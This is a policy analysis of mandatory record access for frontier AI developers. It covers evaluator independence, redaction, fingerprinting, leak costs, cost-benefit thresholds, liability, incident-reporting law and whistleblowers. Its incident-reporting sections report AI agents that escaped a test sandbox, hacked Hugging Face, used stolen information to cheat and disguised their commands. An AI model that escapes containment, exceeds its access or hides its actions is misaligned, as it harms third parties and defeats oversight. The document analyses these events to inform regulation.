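In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI agreed within days. But in October Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had been seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Another person, who knew about past dealings, said that the information a company considers secret can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

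Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

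In its reply, Anthropic concedes an important part of the complaint, since a right to approve a report is editorial control. New firms, which have the least bargaining power, are also subject to that right. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

Past contracts have varied in what they let reviewers publish. METR (2025) had to submit its review of OpenAI's tests on an open-weight model to the company for approval. For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed part of one agent's nickname. Wijk and colleagues could, however, state whether OpenAI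 had removed anything important that the text did not mention. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and, according to CNA, could not independently disclose redactions.

Apollo Research won better terms in November. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's readers will have to trust that the reason OpenAI gives is the real one.

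A legal standard could settle most of this dispute. Companies have good reasons to remove training methods and attack instructions from a public report, but not to edit an evaluator's conclusions or hide that they removed evidence. Evaluators should be free to publish all their conclusions and explain how any redactions weaken them. An authority should receive the unredacted report, so someone other than the company can judge whether the redactions were justified.

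### How to see less and still find violations

| Method | Main weakness | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading room | Slow, and the company may see which files the auditor opens | Yes |
| Redacted public report, full copy for the regulator | The regulator's copy is a target for hackers | Yes, if the law entitles the regulator to the copy |
| Samples instead of bulk copies | Can miss rare violations | Yes |
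| Removal of personal data | Context may still identify people | Partly |
| Digital fingerprints of logs and models | Cannot detect an entry that was false from the start | Yes, for simple facts |
| Secure enclaves | Vulnerable to someone who controls the hardware | In pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Too slow for routine use on the largest models | No |

Auditors confined to a reading room can still make serious findings. The researchers who discovered the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring had an escort and used company laptops that never left the building. Being able to read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff made up for these restrictions. Auditors need software to search large sets of records, so the company should provide computers where they can run their own programs.

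A developer can redact the public version of a report and still give the reviewer the full text. Anthropic did this for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), so METR could compare the two versions. A regulator with a right to the unredacted copy could do the same with an auditor's report.

Sampling protects privacy most when the violation is common. If a filter fails in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in one conversation in a million, the auditor would need about three million for the same chance. For failures that rare, it would be better to let software search the full logs inside the company and show people only the suspicious cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise records too sensitive to share. Auditors would have to check a sample of the summaries against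 the originals, because the AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation often made mistakes.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character in the file changes the code. A developer could send the authority the hash of each test log on the day of the test without revealing the log's contents. An auditor could later recalculate the hash in the reading room to check whether anyone had altered the log since.

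The same method could expose the skipped weapons test. The test system would record the fingerprint of the weights it tested, and the computers that run the released model would calculate the fingerprint of the weights they use. If the two differed, the auditor would know that the company had released a different version, without seeing the weights. Developers often compress a model before release, which also changes the fingerprint, so they would have to log that step. Someone would also have to check that the fingerprint from the computers running the model was genuine.

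Secure enclaves could allow more complex checks. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs an agreed program and produces a signed record of what it ran. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the auditor supplies encrypted test questions, and the enclave releases only the scores. This keeps the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer, which might otherwise train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists a technical report on this problem, *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues.

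Nvidia already sells AI chips with enclave features, but in October 2025 academics extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access, which a developer has to its own computers, so enclaves are better at protecting an honest developer's secrets than at detecting cheating by a dishonest one.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true, such as that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing anything else. It doesn't require trust in hardware. In 2024 researchers could produce one for a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes, but a safety test on a much larger model may need thousands of runs. Even a perfect proof that the company ran the test would not show that the test was any good.

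### How to price the risk of a leak

Inspection adds an expected loss from leaks equal to the increase in the probability of a leak multiplied by the loss if one happens. Only the increase counts, because a developer can lose its secrets without any inspector.

A starting point for estimating the risk of giving auditors access to a model's weights is to assume that it rises in proportion to the number of people with access. Suppose 2,000 employees have access and there is a 2% chance each year that one of them steals or leaks the weights. Ten auditors who are equally trustworthy and work under the same controls would raise that chance by about 0.01 percentage points. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, the auditors' access would add $1 million a year in expected damage.

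If the authority keeps a copy on its own servers, hackers could steal it without any auditor's help. The table compares on-site access with copies, using invented figures.

| What leaks | Loss | Extra yearly chance on site | Expected cost on site | Extra yearly chance with copies | Expected cost with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $20 million | 0.1% | $20,000 | 1% | $200,000 |
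| Training methods | $300 million | 0.5% | $1.5 million | 1.5% | $4.5 million |
| Report on security flaws | $100 million | 0.2% | $200,000 | 1% | $1 million |
| Model weights | $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 1% | $100 million |
| Total | | | $2.7 million | | $105.7 million |

Estimates of the harm from leaked training methods should count the net loss to society. If a leak costs the developer $1 billion and its rivals gain $700 million, the net loss is $300 million, plus any harm from a faster AI race.

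On these assumptions, on-site access adds an expected cost smaller than the price of the cheapest audit, while copying everything adds more than twice the price of the most expensive one. Copying the model weights accounts for nearly all the difference. An authority that copied the other records but left the weights with the developer would face an expected cost of about $6.7 million.

The leak probabilities are the weakest part of this method. Even if evaluators complete 60 audits without a leak, the true chance of a leak could be as high as 5% per audit, at 95% confidence. Some leaks also go unnoticed. An authority should therefore calculate the expected cost with both a low and a high probability, and give auditors access to the weights only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost at the high probability.

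Inspection can also make theft less likely. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring that OpenAI says it has since fixed in its live systems. If a security audit lowered the yearly chance of theft in the example from 2% to 1.9%, it would remove ten times as much risk as the ten auditors added.

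## When do the benefits of inspection exceed its full cost?

Inspection is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds everything society gives up to run it. American agencies routinely make this comparison for car safety and air quality. They have rarely made it for catastrophic risks, which Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, blames more on the agencies' procedures than on cost-benefit analysis. Nobody knows how much inspecting frontier AI developers lowers the chance of a disaster. The costs are easier to estimate, so an analyst can use them to calculate how much inspection would have to lower that chance to be worthwhile.

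### The social test

Suppose inspection lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by Δr, and such an incident would do harm worth H. Inspection also has a yearly value V, because developers fix smaller faults and the authority learns. Inspection passes the test when

Δr × H + V > public cost + developer cost + delay + expected leak losses + losses from wrongful sanctions.

The test counts losses to everyone, not just the developer. It leaves out fines because they only move money from one party to another, but it includes the losses that a wrongful fine causes, such as wasted lawyers' time or a company needlessly withdrawing a useful product.

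Some benefits are easy to count twice. If an auditor finds a broken weapons filter, repairing it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so that benefit belongs in Δr. V covers other repairs, such as closing a gap that exposed users' addresses. Lessons from inspections have value only if they change a decision. If each year of inspections had a 1% chance of leading to a better rule worth $2 billion, the lessons would be worth $20 million a year.

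The following example is illustrative. A regime for a dozen developers costs the authority and the companies $100 million a year, or about $8 million per developer, which is near the low end of the audit costs estimated earlier. Delayed releases cost society another $50 million, and expected leak losses are $20 million. If V and the losses from wrongful sanctions are both zero, the full cost is $170 million a year. Dividing this by H gives the break-even reduction in risk:

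- If a serious incident costs $10 billion, the break-even reduction is 1.7 percentage points a year. Inspection would have to prevent one such incident about every 59 years.
- If it costs $1 trillion, the break-even reduction is 0.017 percentage points, or one incident about every 5,900 years.

Counting the $20 million of lessons would lower these figures to 1.5 and 0.015 points.

The benefit of an inspection regime is limited by the risk that would exist without it. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) considered this limit when they examined the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the money halved the risk, it would break even only if the country would otherwise suffer an attack as costly as those of 11 September about three times every four years. They considered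 this implausible and concluded that the increase was not justified. The table uses their method to show how likely an incident would have to be each year, without inspection, for the $170 million regime to break even.

| Share of the risk that inspection removes | $10 billion incident | $100 billion incident | $1 trillion incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170% (1.7 incidents a year) | 17% | 1.7% |
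| 10% | 17% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.34% | 0.034% |

If inspection removes a tenth of the risk, its benefits cover its full cost when a $10 billion incident would otherwise happen at least once every six years on average, or a $1 trillion incident at least once every 590 years.

### What forecasters think the risk is

The best available estimates concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers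 and orders.

In that scenario, the two safeguards together reduce risk by 0.85 percentage points. Inspectors of AI developers can protect only the first. If the first safeguard accounts for half of the reduction, and such an epidemic costs $1 trillion, the regime would break even if it prevented about two weeks of industry-wide failure of that safeguard each year. Developers' filters do fail. Anthropic's had an 11-month gap, although it affected only contractors' conversations.

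The scenario may be too pessimistic about AI. In an experiment run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with access to AI models had completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast of the probability of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after forecasters saw the result. But the models dated from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have been released since. Forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

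Disagreement among the forecasters matters more than these changes in the median. Before the results came in, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. If the low figure is right and an outbreak costs $1 trillion, eliminating the risk would be worth only $50 million a year, less than a third of what the regime costs. At 1%, the regime would pay for itself by removing a sixtieth of the risk. These forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks that have nothing to do with AI, which inspecting AI developers would not prevent, but they leave out cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

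The assumed harm can also be much larger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case where AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and where a study of how attacks work in practice also gives worrying results. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year. The regime would break even if it prevented one seven-hundredth of that damage. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate reached similar medians, but all were very uncertain.

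### Where the reduction in risk comes from

It helps to divide the reduction into parts that an authority can investigate separately:

Δr = (serious violations a year without inspection) × (share that inspection prevents) × (risk that each violation adds).

Suppose each of a dozen developers would commit a serious violation every two years, or six a year between them. Suppose also that inspection prevents 40% of these, either by deterring the developer or by getting the fault fixed before it does harm, and that each violation adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion incident. Inspection would then cut the yearly risk of such an incident by 0.024 percentage points. That reduction is worth $240 million a year, or $1.41 for each dollar the regime costs.

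The table changes one of these invented inputs at a time.

| Input | Base value | Worse value | Benefit per dollar | Better value | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an incident | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.01 | $10 trillion | $14.12 |
| Risk added by each violation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $0.14 | 1 in 1,000 | $14.12 |
| Violations per developer per year | 0.5 | 0.1 | $0.28 | 2 | $5.65 |
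| Share of violations prevented | 40% | 10% | $0.35 | 80% | $2.82 |
| Direct cost | $100 million | $500 million | $0.42 | $60 million | $1.85 |
| Delay | $50 million | $500 million | $0.39 | None | $2.00 |
| Expected leak losses | $20 million | $1.27 billion | $0.17 | $5 million | $1.55 |

Whether the benefits of inspection exceed its full cost depends mostly on the harm from an incident and the risk added by each violation, because nobody knows either to within a factor of ten. A government that wants a better estimate would learn more from studying how much danger a skipped test or a broken filter creates than from refining its audit budget.

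The costs of inspection outweigh its benefits mainly when the regime is badly designed. The earlier estimates imply a leak cost of $1.27 billion if the authority copies everything, including model weights, from all 12 developers. Delay could cost $500 million if every release had to wait for an outside check, but an authority can avoid both practices.

It also has some control over the share of violations prevented, which is lower than the share it finds. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of skipped tests, but finds them on average halfway through the model's year of use. Half the period of risk has then passed, so even if the developer fixes every violation found immediately, the audit removes only 30% of the risk. To remove more, the audit has to come earlier or deter some developers from skipping the test.

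### How much inspection is enough?

A regime whose total benefits exceed its full cost can still spend too much on its last few audits. Security measures tend to give diminishing returns, because the most cost-effective ones usually come first. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which getting people to report suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance, which was expensive and inconvenient, reduced it by 15%. An authority should therefore compare the cost of the next audit with the benefit it would add.

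**Deeper access or a second audit.** Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and continuous work at levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. These figures are lower than the earlier estimate for a full yearly audit, which also included the developer's staff and computing costs, but they are still useful for comparing levels.

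Suppose a level 1 audit has a 12% chance of finding a skipped test and a level 2 audit has a 60% chance, both within the ranges given earlier. Moving from level 1 to level 2 would cost about $550,000 more and raise the chance of detection by 48 percentage points, or roughly $11,000 per point. A second level 1 audit would cost about $450,000 and raise it by at most 11 points, or more than $40,000 per point.

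Deterrence strengthens the case for deeper audits. Suppose a developer gains $20 million by skipping the test and loses $100 million if sanctioned, and half the violations that auditors find lead to a sanction. The expected penalty is $6 million with one level 1 audit and about $11 million with two, so neither deters the developer. One level 2 audit raises the expected penalty to $30 million, which is enough to deter the developer. Since the developer is already deterred, a second level 2 audit would help only by finding unintentional faults.

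In the base case, each violation prevented is worth $100 million. To break even, a second audit costing $5 million in all would have to prevent one more violation every 20 years at that developer. It could probably do this only if it used a different method from the first audit.

**Random or triggered checks.** Following leads usually reveals more violations than checking at random, but leads get weaker as an authority works down its list. Suppose it has the budget for 20 investigations. The best lead has a 60% chance of revealing a violation, each further lead has a chance five percentage points lower than the one before, and a random check has a 15% chance. The authority should follow the first nine or ten leads and spend the rest of its budget on random checks. In practice it should do somewhat more random checking than this, because only random checks put developers who leave no clues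 at risk of being caught, and the results show how many violations the leads miss.

A bad record is a reason for closer inspection, but the authority should also consider how dangerous a violation at that company would be. A careless developer with a weaker model might commit two violations a year that each add one in 100,000 to the risk. A careful developer with the most capable model might commit one every two years that adds one in 10,000. The careful developer would then create two and a half times as much risk, but an authority that concentrated on the worst offenders would inspect the careless one.

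### Can a large enough harm justify any cost?

Critics can object that a break-even test is too easy to pass. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the $170 million regime needs to lower the yearly risk by only 0.00017 percentage points to break even, and supporters of almost any programme could claim that it does that.

But even a huge harm does not justify unlimited spending if it is unlikely enough. An article in Reason, an American magazine, describes a calculation by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner about an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people. He valued the loss at $3 quadrillion, and astronomers put the yearly chance at between one in 50 million and one in 100 million. The expected loss is therefore $30 million to $60 million a year. A defence system that cost more than that each year would not be worth buying, even if it worked perfectly. Estimates of AI risk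 are mostly guesses, unlike those for asteroid strikes, so an advocate can more easily choose a figure that gives the desired answer.

Comparing regimes with each other is safer, because the result depends less on the assumed harm. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, guidance from the White House budget office, encourages agencies to report measures such as injuries prevented per dollar. The equivalent for AI is the reduction in risk per dollar. Suppose the $170 million regime lowers the risk by 0.024 percentage points and a stricter one lowers it by 0.034 points for $600 million. The cheaper regime removes two and a half times as much risk per dollar, whether a catastrophe costs $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

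This ratio is not enough to decide whether to buy the stricter regime as well. The stricter regime costs another $430 million and reduces the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cost more than $4.3 trillion. If an official reports that threshold, legislators can judge whether a catastrophe would cost that much. They can't do so if the official reports only that the regime will save $10 billion, because that figure depends on an unstated assumption about the cost of a catastrophe.

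Assuming a larger harm can also raise the cost of inspection. In the earlier example, giving ten auditors access to a developer's model weights raised the yearly chance of theft by 0.01 percentage points, or 0.12 points across a dozen developers. If one theft in ten led to the $1 trillion catastrophe, the auditors' access would add 0.012 points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, half of what inspection removed in the base case. If the authority kept copies of the weights, it would add 1.2 points, or 50 times what inspection removed. Assuming a larger catastrophe would then increase the net expected harm from inspection.

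Money spent on one danger is also unavailable for others. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, point out that when society faces several possible catastrophes, averting all of them may be a mistake even if averting any one alone would be worth the cost. A $170 million programme is too small to strain a large country's budget, but the same money could pay for vaccine research or DNA screening. A government worried about engineered viruses should ask whether either of these would reduce risk more per dollar than inspection.

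### When inspection fails the test

Vague standards let companies avoid a rule without openly breaking it. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but it is not always clear which computing counts toward the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used to train V3. If a law allowed such accounting, developers could avoid inspection by shifting work into the part that does not count.

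Counting safety tests towards the threshold can also discourage safety work, because a developer just below it would have a reason to run fewer tests. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, but would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that auditors can check.

Paperwork can use up an audit's budget while preventing little harm. Preparing an environmental impact statement for a US government project cost between $250,000 and $2 million, according to a 2014 official report that O'Keefe and Frazier cite, but the average statement took 1,675 days (over four and a half years). A regulator that counted only the preparation cost would have missed the delay. AI auditors may likewise spend their time looking for missing documents rather than checking whether tests were done. If an audit regime prevented ten filing errors a year, and each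 error would have added one in ten million to the risk of a $1 trillion incident, the benefit would be $1 million a year.

**Fines smaller than the gain from a violation** remove most of the deterrence but leave most of the cost of inspection, so the benefits have to come mainly from repairs. The level 2 audit above removed 30% of the risk through repairs alone, which would be worth $180 million in the base case, barely more than the cost. A level 1 audit that found 12% of violations equally late would remove 6% of the risk, worth $36 million, so it would need to be much cheaper for its benefits to exceed its cost.

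**Developers moving abroad** can make inspection increase risk overall, because a dangerous model can do harm across borders. Suppose four of the 12 developers leave to avoid inspection and then commit twice as many violations, because nobody checks them. Inspection prevents 1.6 violations a year at the eight that stay, but the four that left commit two more a year than before. The EU's law applies to models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based, so a company would gain little by moving its head office, though it could still withdraw its product. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear, and consumers lost about a third of the value they had got from apps. An estimate of a law's net benefit should include such losses, even though some of those apps may have handled data badly.

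**When developers document less**, inspection prevents a smaller share of violations. If that share fell from 40% to 25%, inspection in the base case would return only $0.88 in benefits per dollar of cost.

### Rules that lead companies to do only the minimum

A developer that used to do more than the law required may stop once it knows what inspectors check. Suppose developers in the base case drop voluntary tests that are not on the inspectors' list, and this adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk. The net reduction in risk from inspection then falls from 0.024 points to 0.014, below the 0.017 needed to break even.

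*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum standard can reduce safety when two companies build a product together. One develops a general AI model and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how much safety to build in, and the adapter can add more. Safer products earn more revenue, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

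In a simple version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, each company's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the level it already reaches without regulation. The developer can now add no safety of its own and leave the adapter to meet the standard alone. Safety then falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the adapter's falls to about 0.005, which is still better than giving up. By the same formulas, a lower minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety further, to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level.

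Laufer and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, if a minimum applies only to the adapter and both companies share the revenue, there is always some level just below the unregulated one at which it backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way. Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the developer had to reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety would double and each company's profit would rise to 0.25, because each could rely on the other to do its part.

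*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a newer model that does not produce the backfiring effect. In it, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Minimum standards for either the developer or its customers never reduce total investment in safety in this model, although very strict ones may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to a more realistic treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's developer invests before it negotiates its fee, so cutting safety makes its product worth less to customers, whereas the developer in the earlier model has already secured its share of the revenue when it invests.

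Both models assume perfect enforcement and that safer products are more profitable. The second assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but much less so for tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, which mostly benefit people who never buy the product. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The backfiring effect is therefore a weak argument against inspecting frontier developers, whom the laws described earlier regulate directly, but a stronger one against inspecting only the hospitals and banks that adapt those developers' models.

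## How does mandatory access compare with other enforcement tools?

Inspections can be worth their cost and still be the wrong choice if a government could prevent the same harm for less money by other means. It could rely on lawsuits, incident reports, tips from employees, public disclosure, voluntary testing or approval before release. To compare these with record access, a legislature needs to know what each tool detects, whether it works before or after harm occurs, what it costs, how much it intrudes on companies and users, and how it fails.

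### When liability is enough

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes and lets it choose its own precautions. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

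Differences in **knowledge** favour liability, because frontier developers understand their models far better than officials do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also warn that government lacks technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this field. But these limits are a better argument against detailed technical rules than against record access, which does not require officials to tell developers how to build models and lets them learn what developers' staff already know.

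**Ability to pay** favours regulation over liability because a company can't pay more in damages, or in fines, than it is worth. Suppose that skipping a test gains a developer $10 million and adds a one in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion of harm. The expected damages are $100 million for a developer that could pay in full, but only $5 million for one worth $50 billion, which would therefore profit by skipping the test. Some technology companies are worth much more, but a disaster would probably destroy a good part of their value before the victims could collect.

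**The chance of a lawsuit** also favours regulation, since victims have to know who harmed them and then prove it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue. People who fell ill from an engineered virus would find it even harder to prove that a particular model had helped someone make it. If they could prove it one time in five, the expected bill for even the richest developer in the example would fall from $100 million to $20 million.

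The best argument for liability is its lower administrative cost. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses the example of a restaurant that can spend $2,000 on sprinklers to cut the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking for sprinklers costs $500. If the maximum fine is $100,000, a regulator has to inspect 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, which costs an average of $10 per restaurant. Under liability, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. A restaurant without them would have a 4% chance of paying $100,000, so it installs them. Fires then strike only 1% of restaurants, and the court's checks cost an average of $5 per restaurant.

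Liability is cheaper here because it leads to fewer checks on restaurants that install sprinklers, whereas an inspector visits them as often as any other restaurant. This assumes that the restaurant can pay for the damage and that the cause of the fire is clear. Shavell accepts that regulation may be better if either assumption fails, and both would probably fail in an AI catastrophe.

Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he found that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together, since regulators lack information and companies sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. For frontier AI, liability suits everyday harms that a developer can afford to pay for and a victim can trace to the developer, while regulation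 is needed for rare harms.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The first big wave of state lawsuits roughly follows that division. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, each in its own courts. Most of their claims concern harm that families can see. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm while OpenAI told parents it was safe. OpenAI says it has built in protections for younger users and will keep improving them. The states want financial penalties and orders against misleading claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that they still have to prove their allegations.

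Some of the claims concern conduct that outsiders cannot see. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately. They will need the test records to prove that. A court can order a company to hand over documents once a case is under way, so a lawsuit gives some access to records, but only to people who already know enough to sue.

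States can also demand documents before they sue. New York's attorney general, who is investigating OpenAI, subpoenaed the company about its advertising, handling of health data, activities involving minors and internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. These suits and subpoenas are therefore a poor example of an alternative to records access, because the attorneys general depend on that access themselves.

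### Incident reports

Self-reporting can save an authority a lot of investigation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that adding self-reporting to any enforcement scheme with some chance of a check can lower its cost without weakening deterrence. Violators lose nothing by confessing if the certain penalty for doing so equals the expected penalty for staying silent, and the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess.

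Suppose an authority audits half of 12 developers each year at $5 million per audit, and three of the 12 have broken a rule. Without self-reporting, it spends $30 million on six audits. If the three violators report themselves, it audits half of the other nine and spends $22.5 million on average. Deterrence stays the same because the gain or loss from breaking the rule hasn't changed.

The real saving would be smaller, because a developer that confesses to filing an incident report late may also be hiding a skipped test, and a sensible authority would still audit it. The scheme also works only if developers that stay silent risk being caught. If there were no chance of a check, no developer would accept a penalty for confessing. Suppose a developer that fails to report an incident has a 5% chance of being discovered and then pays California's maximum fine of $1 million. Its expected penalty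 is $50,000, which may be less than the cost of having lawyers and engineers prepare the report and answer questions about it.

Developers also can't report what they have not noticed, such as the gap that Anthropic found in its weapons filters after 11 months.

#### Why California's law probably did not cover the Hugging Face breach

A reporting duty can also miss serious events because of how legislators define an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm, from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and caused no damage on that scale.

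The fourth kind needs no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July:

- **Deception.** The models broke out of their test environment and used stolen information to cheat, but the public did not know whether they had tried to hide this.
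- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not whether its models would deceive OpenAI, so the breach arguably meets this condition.
- **Materially increased risk.** This is the hardest to show, because the damage was limited and very far from a mass disaster.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and Goyal and colleagues state more firmly that it did not. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deception, so Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading is safer. Wijk and colleagues later found that some agents had disguised which commands they ran, which slightly strengthens the case for deception but is not evidence that the third condition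 was met.

Nobody knows how many similar incidents companies have not disclosed. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. Within weeks, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

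Legislators could easily broaden the definition of a reportable event. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and would allow periodic reports for less urgent events. But the reports would still contain too little information. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, from which officials would not learn how secure the test environment was or how long OpenAI took to notice the escape. Arnold and Llerena therefore want authorities to have investigative powers as well.

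### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal the violations that auditors are least likely to find. If a manager tells an engineer to alter a test log, an auditor may believe the log, but the engineer knows it was altered.

The United States pays for such information about securities fraud. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, so an authority that invites tips also has to pay staff to sort them.

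Tips and access to records work together. One whistleblower explained complicated transactions to the SEC's investigators, told them which witnesses and documents mattered, and helped them write subpoenas. This help saved the investigators a good deal of time, but they still needed a legal power to obtain the documents.

Receiving tips does not compel an authority to act. Between the 2023 and 2026 fiscal years, tips to the SEC rose from 18,000 to 26,000 while its enforcement actions fell from 784 to 348, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The agency's leaders presented the fall as a choice to bring fewer, more serious cases.

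It is hard to measure whether federal whistleblower rewards deter fraud, because they became available for tips about all listed American companies at about the same time. Some states, however, already paid for tips about fraud at companies in which their pension funds had invested, so the federal programme changed less for those companies. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared them with companies that state rewards had not covered. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that a score estimating the risk of accounting fraud fell by up to 22% at the newly covered companies after the federal programme began, more than it fell at the others. This is good evidence of deterrence, but it is indirect, because a lower score does not prove that a company committed less fraud.

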